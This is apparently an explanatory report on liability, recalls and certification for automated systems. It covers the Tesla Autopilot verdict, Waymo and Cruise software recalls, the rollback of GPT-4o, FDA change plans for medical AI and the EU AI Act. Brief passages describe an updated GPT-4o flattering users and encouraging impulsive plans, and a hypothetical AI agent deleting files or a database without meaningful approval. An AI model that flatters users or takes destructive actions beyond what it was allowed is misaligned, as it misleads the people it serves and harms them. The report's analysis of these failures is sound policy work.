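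Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement offer, according to Electrek (2026). After the verdict, it asked Bloom to set the award aside or reduce it, arguing that Florida caps punitive damages at three times the compensation a defendant actually owes. That cap would limit punitive damages to $127.7 million and the total award to about $170 million. The two sides had also agreed before trial to limit punitive damages, but they disagreed about the terms, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash*. Tesla said the limit was three times its own share of the compensation. The claimants said it was a multiple of the whole $129 million, and three times that is $387 million, so the $200 million punitive award would stand.

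Bloom refused Tesla's request in February 2026, holding that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict, Insurance Journal (2026) reports. The case then went to a federal appeals court. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to overturn the judgment or at least apply the three-to-one cap, according to the Chinese news site ifeng (2026). Punitive damages look like the most vulnerable part of the award. In February 2025 a Florida appeals court refused to allow them in *Tesla v. Banner*, another Autopilot case, because the court considered the system state of the art. Bloom said that case was different because the claimants before her had evidence of what Tesla knew and could have fixed.

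### The trials Tesla won in California

Tesla had won two earlier jury trials in California, both in 2023. Justine Hsu sued after her Model S swerved into a kerb in Los Angeles with Autopilot on and the airbag injured her face. Tesla argued that she had used Autopilot on city streets against the manual's advice, and the jury awarded her nothing. In the other case, a Model 3 left a highway in Riverside County, hit a palm tree and caught fire, killing its driver, Micah Lee, and seriously injuring two passengers. Lee had been drinking, and Tesla disputed that Autopilot was on. The jury found no manufacturing defect.

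In both California cases, the claimants said that the car had malfunctioned on its own, so they had to prove that it had. In Miami, the claimants could accept that McGee had misused the car and argue that Tesla should have expected it. McGee, like Hsu, had used Autopilot on a road it was unsuited to. This had helped Tesla in Hsu's case, but it helped the claimants in Miami, who asked why the car had allowed it. The timing also differed, as NHTSA's criticism of Autopilot became public only after the California verdicts.

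The victims also differed. Benavides was the first of these cases brought for someone outside the car, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. Benavides and Angulo had not chosen Autopilot or ignored its chimes or manual, so a jury that blamed McGee still had a reason to compensate them. Three verdicts on such different facts cannot establish how juries will treat Autopilot in general, especially as Tesla's crash cases often end in dismissal or settlement (Fortune, 2025).

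### Who holds the crash data

An expert can examine a burnt toaster in the owner's kitchen, but Tesla held much of the evidence about McGee's car. According to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash*, the company repeatedly denied having some of the crash data until the claimants' forensic expert recovered it. Tesla said it had made an honest mistake. Bloom had found before trial that the company did not act in bad faith and that the claimants had suffered no prejudice. Tesla later complained that the claimants' lawyers still used the episode to suggest a cover-up.

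Even on Tesla's account, the episode shows how much a claimant may depend on the manufacturer's search of its own files. Moore used video from the car, marked with the objects it had detected, to argue that there had been time to brake or sound an alarm. Tesla answered that the detection came from a "shadow mode", which collects data for future features and cannot operate the brakes. Outsiders could hardly have known that from the video alone. A family without the money for a forensic expert might have had only McGee's confession, which implicates only him. The 2024 directive will allow European courts to order disclosure in such cases.

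### Removing the driver

Under the UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a car qualifies as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it in order to intervene. McGee's version of Autopilot would fail that test, because a Level 2 system depends on such monitoring. Authorised vehicles as a group must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. According to 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK’s Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, each authorisation must also specify how the user switches the feature on and off and where it may operate. A restriction on where the feature works, like the one Tesla left out, would therefore be a condition of approval.

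Every authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, a company with continuing responsibility for how it drives. This will be the carmaker or possibly the software supplier, according to SCL's *The UK’s Automated Vehicles Act*. The person in the seat becomes a "user-in-charge", who must be in a position to take control but is not controlling the car. The user commits no offence if the car runs a red light while the self-driving feature is on. This immunity has exceptions, such as when the car asks the user to take over and the time allowed runs out.

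CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* explains that injured people claim from the vehicle's insurer under an earlier act, passed in 2018. They do not have to prove a defect, and the insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. Under these rules, if McGee had been in an authorised car that drove itself through the junction, Benavides's family would not have needed experts on monitoring or reasonable alternative designs.

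The act would not remove every argument about who was driving. McGee had his foot on the accelerator, so a British court might find that he was controlling the car and was no longer a user-in-charge. Drivers of Level 2 cars also remain responsible under the existing rules, although the act makes it an offence to market driver assistance misleadingly as self-driving. Carrilho wrote in September 2026 that the government aims to have the whole scheme operating in 2027, so no court has tested it on a real crash.

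### The supervising user of an AI agent

An AI agent's user is often in a position like McGee's. The developer tells the user to check the agent's work, and the agent asks for approval before risky steps. If the first hundred requests are harmless, many people will approve the next one without reading it. The developer can foresee this, and may have logs of users approving long commands within a second, much as Tesla had records of McGee's strikeouts. After Benavides, a developer could not safely assume that telling users to supervise the agent puts all the blame on them. A court could ask why the agent kept accepting approvals from users who hadn't had time to read the requests, or why it could delete files at all in an account meant for testing.

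The comparison is weaker here because an agent's user may be less able to prevent harm than a driver. McGee had a licence, a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet and the ability to brake. The claimants' own expert agreed that McGee was better placed than Tesla to prevent the crash in the last five seconds. An agent's user may see only a summary of what the agent has done, perhaps after it has sent the email or deleted the database. Recognising a dangerous command can take more expertise than recognising a stop sign, and one person may be supervising several agents at once. It then makes less sense to give the user most of the fault, though a user who switched off the approval step would be more like McGee.

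Some agents have no supervisor when they cause harm. A firm may leave one working overnight and read the results in the morning. No one is then supervising the agent who could be assigned 67 per cent of the blame, as the Tesla driver was. A court would have to look at earlier decisions, such as the developer's choice of safeguards and the firm's choice to leave the agent running with access to its systems. Britain settled who is responsible for self-driving cars by naming a company before the car goes on the road. For agents, responsibility is usually set out only in the contract between the firm and the developer, which does not bind the people the agent harms.

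## Driverless-car recalls: withdrawing behaviour instead of parts

Recalls of driverless cars deal mostly with how the cars behave on the road, whereas a traditional recall deals with a faulty part that a dealer replaces. On 19 November 2026 Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, filed two recalls covering its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. Some had driven into closed freeway lanes, and the cars also had trouble staying stopped for police hand signals, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Waymo had already corrected the second problem with a software update. It had no repair for the first, so it kept its cars off freeways.

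### How an American vehicle recall works

Under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, a defect includes "any defect in performance, construction, a component, or material". The definition is circular, but it covers performance, and a car can perform dangerously without a broken part. In United States v. General Motors (1975), a case about truck wheels that broke, a federal appeals court held that vehicles are defective if a significant number of them fail in normal operation. The court counted failures caused by foreseeable abuse, such as overloading. It also held that the government could rely on the record of failures without identifying the engineering fault behind them.

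A manufacturer must recall vehicles if a defect creates an unreasonable risk to safety. It usually decides to do so itself, often while NHTSA, the federal car-safety regulator, is investigating. NHTSA can also order a recall, which the manufacturer can challenge in court.

Once the manufacturer has decided on a recall, it has five working days to report to NHTSA. Waymo's safety board, for example, chose to recall cars over their handling of freeway construction zones on Monday 8 June 2026, and the company reported that Friday. The report must describe the defect, the vehicles, the events behind the decision and the remedy. The manufacturer must then notify owners and provide a free repair, a replacement or a refund.

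NHTSA does not approve the remedy in advance. It checks the paperwork and tracks how many vehicles get the repair. If the problem seems to continue, it can open a "recall query" into whether the remedy works and can order a better one.

Much of this procedure is unnecessary for robotaxis. Waymo owns all its affected cars, so it has no customers to notify. The recall system still covers the cars even though Waymo has not sold them, whereas strict liability under section 402A might not.

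### The Cruise recall of 2023

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a robotaxi company controlled by General Motors. The car braked hard but still hit her. It stopped, then tried to pull over out of traffic and dragged her forward.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software had misclassified the impact as a side collision. The car should have stayed where it was, although pulling over is often sensible after a side collision. Cruise recalled all 950 units of its driverless software. It estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

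The remedy was an update to the software that detects collisions. Cruise said that a car with the update would have remained stationary on 2 October. It installed the new version on its supervised test cars and promised to install it on the driverless cars before they returned to service.

Cruise's recall of 300 vehicles in April 2023 was hard to describe in the terms of an ordinary recall. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) lists software versions where the form asks for a model. The software had mispredicted the movements of articulated vehicles, such as buses with a joint in the middle. Cruise had updated every affected car more than a week before it filed the report.

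The system also depends on what the manufacturer tells the regulator. Cruise met NHTSA the day after the San Francisco crash, but its first written reports left out the dragging. In 2024 it agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty for the omission.

### Waymo's recalls

Waymo's first three recalls, between February 2024 and May 2025, followed collisions with objects such as a utility pole and a pickup truck being towed. Most of the later recalls involved cars that broke traffic rules or drove where they should not have.

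| Recall | Vehicles | Behaviour | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Moved off while a school bus was still signalling traffic to stop | Software update, finished before the recall |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed for flooded lanes on faster roads but did not stop | Limits on where and in what weather the cars drove, with a final remedy to follow |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Entered freeway construction zones and drove through at speed | Pause in freeway driving, then a software update |
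| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes and kept driving | No freeway driving, with a software remedy to follow |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand | Software update, finished before the recall |

The school-bus recall is the best example of a defect without a flawed part. American drivers must stop for a school bus while its red lights flash and its stop arm is out. Waymo had also designed its cars to avoid obstructing buses. In August 2025 it released software with a new method of predicting what other road users intended to do. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) says that a car waiting for a school bus could then calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on. The danger came from combining two reasonable behaviours, keeping out of a bus's way and predicting its movements, and inspecting the car's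 hardware would not have revealed it.

Waymo's monitoring picked up the first known case on 22 September. Its engineers found the cause in October, and the company repaired every car with an update between 5 and 17 November. Waymo decided on 2 December to issue a recall, two weeks after it had finished the repair. It reported 12 police citations and no collisions.

The violations continued after the update. Austin's school district told NHTSA about five more in November, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot order recalls, is examining two incidents from January 2026. On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 cars. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the remedy was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe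 into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

That fact alone does not prove that the update failed. Violations had a full year to accumulate after the update and only about two months before it, and by then schools were watching for them. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*). A better measure would be the number of violations per encounter with a stopped bus, before and after the update. Waymo also said the update made its cars better than human drivers at handling these encounters. Even if so, NHTSA still has to establish whether Waymo repaired the defect it reported.

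The flood recall withdrew a behaviour without changing the driving software. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed and drove into it. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) says the company responded the same day by changing its maps and stopping the cars from driving when floods were likely. NHTSA accepted this as an interim remedy but told Waymo to amend its report to describe the final one.

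The freeway recalls show how hard it can be to know when it is safe to lift such restrictions. In April 2026 six Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving, made changes and lifted the restrictions. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes closed for construction. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software had failed to recognise the zones or had given too much weight to avoiding other hazards. Waymo stopped freeway driving again, wrote an update and installed it on every driverless car by 29 June.

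Eleven more incidents occurred in closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November. Waymo filed a new recall and did not describe it as a failure of the June remedy, but the two problems look closely related. California's Department of Motor Vehicles had already banned Waymo from the state's freeways, citing "recurring incursions" into construction zones. It changed Waymo's permit on 11 November (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*), eight days before the company filed the recall. A regulator that issues permits can stop the behaviour first and wait for the company to show that it has a solution.

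### Tesla's Autopilot recall

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars because Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". The cars steered and braked as Tesla had designed them to. The regulator, NHTSA, had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a part (*Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, 2024). Because recall law covers foreseeable misuse, NHTSA did not have to divide the blame between Tesla and each driver, as the jury did in Benavides's case.

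Tesla's remedy was a five-part software update. Among other things, it made warnings larger, checked drivers' attention more strictly in some situations and suspended Autopilot for a week if a driver repeatedly ignored the warnings.

Another part dealt with drivers who nudged the steering wheel and did not notice that this had turned off automatic steering but left cruise control on. Tesla offered a setting that turned both off together, so that the car would slow noticeably. But owners of cars already on the road had to find the setting in a menu and switch it on. They could also switch it off again, and NHTSA's testers were able to do so while driving.

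NHTSA opened a recall query into Tesla's software update in April 2024. Its *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists 20 crashes in cars that already had the update. Nine cars hit something ahead, six lost their grip on the road and five crashed after the driver accidentally cancelled the steering. When testers covered the camera that watches the driver, they found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. Philip Koopman, who studies automated driving at Carnegie Mellon University, accused Tesla of trying to do "the least possible remedy" (Fortune, 2024).

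The tests are stronger evidence against the remedy than the twenty crashes, because twenty could be many or few depending on how far people drove with Autopilot on. NHTSA therefore demanded weekly mileage figures for cars with and without the update.

NHTSA also asked why Tesla had released two other updates outside the recall, one to reduce crashes on wet roads and one to reduce crashes in turn lanes. Both problems had come up in the original investigation. A carmaker that sends out updates all the time can treat some safety repairs as routine, which it could hardly do if it were replacing a brake part in two million cars. If a repair isn't part of a recall, NHTSA may never check whether it works.

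### How many clean miles prove a repair?

A recall of badly soldered toasters may cover thousands of units of which only a few are dangerous, but a fault in shared software is present in every vehicle that runs it. This is why seven cars could make the same sort of mistake in one region on one day. On the federal recall form, where manufacturers estimate the percentage of vehicles with the defect, Cruise and Waymo entered 100 per cent for the recalls described above.

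A software remedy can also reach every copy. Most owners of the Toastmaster appliances recalled in 1990 ignored the first notice. Waymo took twelve days to update how its fleet responds to school buses, and less than a day to restrict the fleet's driving because of floods. Software recalls therefore do extremely well on the usual measure, the share of units repaired.

That measure is weak evidence of whether the repair works. A new soldered joint has a known design, but a software update creates a new version of the product that may have its own faults. An update introduced the school-bus defect, and the remedy came with other changes to how the cars behaved around buses.

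Road testing can set a limit on how often the new version fails. Suppose it fails on average p times per mile. The probability of driving n miles without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

If a fleet fails at a rate of p per mile, the probability that it drives n miles without a failure is about e⁻ᵖⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when pn is about 3. So if a fleet drives n miles without a failure, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n per mile. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a car fails less than once per million miles therefore takes about three million miles without a failure.

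In October 2025 Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, according to NHTSA. At that pace, the waiting times would be as follows.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean miles needed | Time at two million miles a week |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One per million miles | 3 million | 11 days |
| One per 10 million miles | 30 million | 15 weeks |
| One per 100 million miles | 300 million | Nearly 3 years |

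The last two rows are the ends of the range that Cruise estimated for its defect. Even a fleet as busy as Waymo's would need between 15 weeks and nearly three years without a recurrence to show that such a fault had become rarer. One recurrence would raise the upper bound on the fault's rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

The calculation assumes that the software stays the same, so strictly the count starts again with every release. In eight weeks on one version, the fleet drives 16 million miles, which can rule out a failure rate of about one in five million miles but not one in 10 million. The miles must also include the hazard. Three million miles driven during the summer holidays would provide almost no evidence about how the software handles school buses. For that fault it makes more sense to count encounters. If the cars encountered a stopped school bus 3,000 times without a violation, that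 would put the rate below about one in 1,000.

Engineers do have other evidence. Most of the code in an update is usually unchanged, so miles driven on the old version are still partly relevant, and simulation can repeat a rare event thousands of times. Cruise's claim about 2 October rests on simulation. But people can simulate only the situations they have thought of. A car that stays still in a replay of one crash may misread the next one, just as Waymo's cars drove into closed lanes again after an update meant to help them recognise construction zones.

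### Recalling an AI model

A developer that runs an AI model on its own servers controls every copy, much as Waymo controls its fleet. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. Three days later OpenAI began restoring the previous version, and it finished in about a day.

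OpenAI's explanation resembles Waymo's account of the school buses. OpenAI had made several changes that each seemed beneficial, including training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it thought the combination had caused the problem. Automated tests and a trial with a small group of users had given good results. Some expert testers had thought the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for flattery.

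A rollback has an advantage over a repair because the previous version has already been in use. If users have held a billion conversations with it, those conversations are evidence of how it behaves, whereas a newly patched model has no such evidence. But the previous version has its own faults, and rolling back does not help if the fault being corrected was already present in it.

When OpenAI corrected GPT-4o, it published an explanation, but unlike a carmaker, it had no duty to report the defect to a safety regulator within five days, and no regulator could open a query into the remedy. American law has no general recall regime for AI models, but the European Union's AI Act allows the European Commission to require the withdrawal or recall of a general-purpose model.

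The US government has nevertheless forced a withdrawal by other means. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June 2026 to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Export controls restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners. They can take a hosted model out of use quickly, but they were not written for defects, so the government does not have to show that the product is defective, and the developer does not have to offer customers a repair, replacement or refund. A business whose software relied on one of the models would have had to find a substitute or do without for nineteen days.

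Recalls like these don't work once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that are needed to run it. In April 2024 a Microsoft team published the weights of a model called WizardLM-2 and soon took them down, saying it had forgotten a required test for toxic output. By then people had downloaded the files, and some had posted copies elsewhere.

Microsoft could not retrieve those copies, just as Toastmaster could not collect appliances from people who ignored its letters. Unlike toasters, model weights do not wear out, and their users can copy them and alter them, for instance by training away the safeguards. The developer can publish a corrected version, and websites and cloud companies can stop offering the old one. These steps would reach many ordinary users, but people who prefer the dangerous version can keep it. The only safety check that applies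 to every copy is therefore one made before publication.

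## Medical devices approved to change after sale

Regulators normally approve a product with a fixed design. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) makes an exception for medical devices whose manufacturers describe future changes and commit to a way of testing them. Manufacturers do this in a predetermined change control plan, which FDA reviews along with the original device.

### How FDA authorises devices

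FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Many low-risk devices need no review before sale, and most others reach the market by one of three routes. The most common is a premarket notification, or 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, called the predicate. If a device of low or moderate risk has no predicate, the manufacturer can make a De Novo request instead. The riskiest devices, such as artificial heart valves, generally need premarket approval, which requires evidence that the device itself is reasonably safe and effective.

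Nearly all AI medical devices have come through the 510(k) route, which does not require a trial on patients (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025, *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*).

Changing a device after FDA has authorized it can require a new submission to the agency. A cleared device needs a new 510(k) if a change could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness, or if its intended use changes in a major way. The rule is stricter for devices with premarket approval, because any change that affects safety or effectiveness generally needs a supplementary application. Manufacturers only have to document smaller changes or report them periodically.

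These rules suit a pump whose manufacturer redesigns a valve every few years, but they are awkward for software that learns from new scans. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* raises the concern that such software could drift from the version FDA reviewed. FDA aims to decide on a 510(k) within 90 days, not counting the time it waits for the manufacturer's answers, so a manufacturer that made a significant change every month would have about three submissions under review at once. The manufacturer could leave the software unchanged, but then patients would miss the improvements, and accuracy might fall anyway as hospitals bought new scanners.

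### The change plan

FDA proposed change plans in 2019, and the first ones appeared as early as 2020, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Congress gave them a clear legal basis in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under that section, a manufacturer needs no new submission for a change that is consistent with an authorised plan (U.S. Code, *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 360e–4*).

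The device must be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a manufacturer cannot sell an unsafe device on the promise of an update. Congress also limited which versions a competitor may use as a predicate, the existing device with which it compares its own product. The competitor may use only the version FDA originally authorised or an updated version that FDA has cleared in a later submission. This prevents a chain of comparisons based on updates that FDA has never examined.

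FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends the same three-part plan as the 2024 edition, which describes each part in detail.

The description of modifications lists the planned changes. FDA wants a limited number of specific changes, such as retraining on new images, accepting images from another make of scanner, or improving results for a group of patients for whom data were scarce. The manufacturer must keep the device within its intended use. The description should state how often the device will change, whether people or software will make the changes, and whether all units will change in the same way. Units could change differently if, for example, a program that recommends ventilator settings adapted to the patients of one hospital.

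In the modification protocol, the manufacturer describes how it will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update, and sets the pass marks in advance. The test data must be kept from the developers, who could otherwise tune the model to it, and should generally come from different hospitals than the training data.

In the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together. Changes that are harmless separately can be dangerous in combination, as Waymo found with school buses.

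If a manufacturer departs from its plan, the device generally becomes "adulterated" and "misbranded" under federal law, and FDA can seize it or ask a court to stop its sale.

### One device, three updates

One of FDA's hypothetical devices examines chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes and moves suspicious images up the radiologist's queue. Suppose the plan lets the manufacturer retrain it on new X-rays. The locked test set contains 2,000 X-rays that the developers cannot see, 400 of which show a misplaced tube. The plan requires the program to flag at least 90 per cent of those 400, a share known as its sensitivity.

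Because 400 images are only a sample, the plan requires the lower end of the 95 per cent confidence interval to be above the floor. If the program has a measured sensitivity of s on n images, the lower end is approximately

s − 1.96 × √(s(1 − s)/n)

With 400 images, the program must flag at least 371 to pass.

| Update | Result on the locked test set | What the manufacturer may do |
| --- | --- | --- |
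| Retrained on X-rays from six more hospitals | Flags 376 of 400 (94%); lower end 91.7% | Release it without a new submission |
| Retrained to reduce false alarms | Flags 368 of 400 (92%); lower end 89.3% | Record the failure and keep the old version |
| Extended to detect collapsed lungs | Irrelevant, because the plan does not cover this use | Apply to FDA before releasing it |

The update that reduces false alarms fails the test even though its measured sensitivity was above 90 per cent, because its true sensitivity could plausibly be below 90. The manufacturer may repeat the test only if the failure was unrelated to the plan, for instance if some image files were corrupted. In FDA's own version of the collapsed-lung update, the new function is as accurate as the original, but the manufacturer must still make a new submission.

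A real plan would also need a limit on false alarms. Otherwise a program could achieve perfect sensitivity by flagging every X-ray, which would make it useless for setting priorities.

Repeated testing is a less obvious weakness. A version whose true sensitivity is exactly 90 per cent has about a 4 per cent chance of flagging 371 or more images. If the manufacturer tested twenty such versions and their results were independent, the chance of at least one passing would be roughly one half. Versions of the same program share many errors, so the real chance would be lower, but the manufacturer could still release a version that passed by luck. FDA asks manufacturers who reuse test data how they will prevent this kind of bias.

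Locked test data also go out of date. If hospitals switch to a tube that looks different on an X-ray, a program can keep passing the old test while missing the new tubes. FDA therefore wants manufacturers to add or substitute newer test data and to monitor the device in use.

A company has used a plan in this way for Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* explains that the updated version had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity and for specificity, the share of people without the disease whom the test correctly clears. No patient's data could appear in both the training set and the test set, and the updated version could not be materially worse than the original for particular groups of patients.

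### Few devices seem to learn in use

Most AI devices do not have a change plan. Of the 168 that FDA authorised in 2024, 28 (16.7 per cent) had one, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. Fifteen of the 28 were radiology devices. By July 2025 FDA had authorised more than 1,200 AI devices, TechTarget reports, many of them before change plans were available.

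A device can have a change plan without learning by itself. Fibresolve, for example, is locked, so its behaviour changes only when the company releases a new version. There seems to be no public count of authorised devices that learn while hospitals use them, but they are probably rare. In 2019 FDA described the AI devices it had authorised as typically locked. Its 2024 guidance allows plans for automatic updates, but FDA calls this an evolving area and suggests that manufacturers limit how far the software can change itself. For now, change plans mostly provide evidence about products that people update, which are an easier problem than products that update themselves.

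### Recalls of AI devices

Lee and colleagues matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024. They counted each pairing of a recall with a device as one event and found 182 events involving 60 devices, or 6.3 per cent of the 950. The most common cause was diagnostic or measurement error, with 109 events.

Of the 182 recalls, 79 (43 per cent) happened within a year of clearance, about double the rate that earlier research had found for 510(k) devices in general. Even so, 96.6 per cent of new AI devices went a year without a recall. Some devices were recalled many times, which had a large effect on the count.

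The researchers also checked FDA's summaries for evidence that the manufacturer had tested the device on patient data, either from existing records or in a new trial. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported test, after adjusting for the type of company, the period of clearance and the medical specialty (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). The odds were 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded companies. The researchers suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too quickly. Another possible explanation is that public companies sell more units, so more users can notice a fault.

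The study did not compare devices with and without change plans, so it cannot show whether the plans are safe. It also left out software updates that manufacturers did not label as recalls. The early recalls are still a reason for caution, because if many faults appear only when hospitals start using a device, an update that has passed a locked test may have such faults too.

### When approval bars a lawsuit

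FDA approval can protect a medical device manufacturer from most injury claims, whereas certification gives a toaster manufacturer little protection in court. Section 521 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act prevents states from imposing device safety requirements that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. Courts can treat a successful claim under state law as such a requirement, because a jury that finds a design defective is effectively requiring a different one.

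The protection depends on how the device reached the market. Lora Lohr needed emergency surgery in 1990 after her pacemaker failed, allegedly because of a defect in the lead, the wire that connects the device to the heart. FDA had cleared the pacemaker through the 510(k) route. In Medtronic v. Lohr (1996), the US Supreme Court let her claims proceed because FDA had only found the device equivalent to older ones and had not required any particular design. The court noted that a 510(k) review took FDA an average of 20 hours, compared with 1,200 hours for premarket approval.

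Charles Riegel was injured in 1996 when a balloon catheter burst in his coronary artery. His doctor had inflated it to 10 atmospheres, above the label's limit of 8. This catheter did have premarket approval, and in Riegel v. Medtronic (2008) the Supreme Court held by eight votes to one that federal law barred his claims over its design and labelling. FDA had judged this particular device safe and effective, and the manufacturer could not make changes affecting safety without FDA's permission. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented, arguing that Congress had not meant to take away injured patients' remedies. Patients can still sue if the manufacturer broke a federal requirement and state law imposes a matching duty.

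Nearly all AI devices come through the 510(k) route, so Lohr leaves most of their manufacturers open to lawsuits. The law is less certain for De Novo devices. FDA writes special requirements for these devices and expects those requirements to cover a device's change plan if it has one. Courts have sometimes held that such specific requirements bar claims, as in Papike v. Tambrands (1997), which concerned warnings on tampons.

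For devices with premarket approval, change plans make it unclear whether a patient can sue over a later version. If version 7 of such a device missed a tumour that version 6 would have found, the manufacturer would argue that FDA approved the plan and every kind of change in it, so a jury could not demand anything stricter. The patient would reply that FDA never saw version 7. The patient could add that the manufacturer in Riegel's case had to sell the catheter as approved, whereas this manufacturer could lawfully have kept version 6, because a plan permits updates without requiring them.

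The Supreme Court decided Riegel fourteen years before Congress passed section 515C, which does not mention injury claims. If version 7 passed all the agreed tests, the manufacturer probably has the better argument that federal law bars the patient's claim, because a state ban on releasing an update that FDA had allowed looks like an additional requirement. If that argument succeeded, the patient would have no claim, even though only the manufacturer had checked version 7.

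If the manufacturer skipped a test or released a version that failed one, the patient could rely on the exception for violations of federal requirements. To prove the violation, the patient would need the test results, which the manufacturer keeps, much as Tesla held the data on McGee's crash. FDA recommends publishing a summary of the planned changes and tests, but manufacturers may leave out trade secrets.

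### Changes that nobody described

A plan covers only changes that the manufacturer can describe beforehand, and the European Union's AI Act has a similar rule. Another of FDA's hypothetical devices sounds an alarm when a patient in intensive care becomes unstable. After retraining, the device unexpectedly gains the ability to predict instability before it begins. This could save lives, but the plan contains no method for testing predictions, so the manufacturer needs a new submission before offering the device for that purpose.

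The limit is more serious for devices based on generative AI, which produces text or other content. Many of these rely on a foundation model, a general-purpose model that another company develops and updates. A manufacturer can't describe changes that the other company hasn't announced. The manufacturer could insist on a fixed version, but that company may eventually withdraw it.

In August 2026 FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* asked for public comment on such devices without proposing rules. Covington reports that FDA would still hold the device manufacturer responsible for evaluating the finished product, and that it asked how contracts and technical controls could help manufacturers detect changes to the underlying model. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026)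 describes the options for controlling changes, which range from keeping internal records to getting FDA's permission for each change and include change plans.

Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, thinks change plans could help, but points out that a generative device's performance may drift without any distinct modification. She also criticises FDA for not discussing how manufacturers should set pass marks for devices whose answers vary. The feeding-tube program either flags an X-ray or does not, so its manufacturer can count the errors. A chatbot that advises patients can be wrong in many more ways, such as leaving out a warning or sounding too confident, and its manufacturer would have to decide in advance which to test for.

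FDA also asked whether AI agents used as medical devices need extra oversight. An agent that reads test results and orders drugs might misread an unusual result and order the wrong drug while running the version that FDA reviewed. A change plan would not apply because the device had not changed.

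## Certifying AI systems that have no single purpose

Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, the checks an AI system needs depend mainly on its intended purpose, the use its maker specifies. This works well for software that only ranks job applicants, but is harder to apply to a general-purpose AI agent, which may both draft a firm's letters and screen its job applicants. The United States has no comparable scheme, but members of Congress have proposed checking the most advanced models based on what they can do, whatever their purpose.

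### Certifying a system with one purpose

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants by their CVs. Under the AI Act, this company is the provider, because it developed the software and supplies it under its own name. An employer that uses the software is the deployer.

The provider first specifies the intended purpose. Under Article 3 of the Act, authorities can look for it in the instructions, advertising, sales statements and technical documentation. A provider that advertises software for use in hiring therefore gains little by writing "not for hiring" in the manual.

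The purpose then determines the risk class. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels, from banned practices such as social scoring down to minimal or no risk, and gives CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk use. Annex III to the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including employment, education and law enforcement. An AI system is also high-risk if it is a product that needs an independent check under certain other EU laws, or a safety component of one. Many medical devices need such a check.

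High-risk systems must meet requirements on matters such as training data, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. The Act states these requirements in general terms. For example, it demands an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no percentage. European standards bodies supply the detail in harmonised standards, and authorities presume that a provider who follows these standards meets the requirements they cover.

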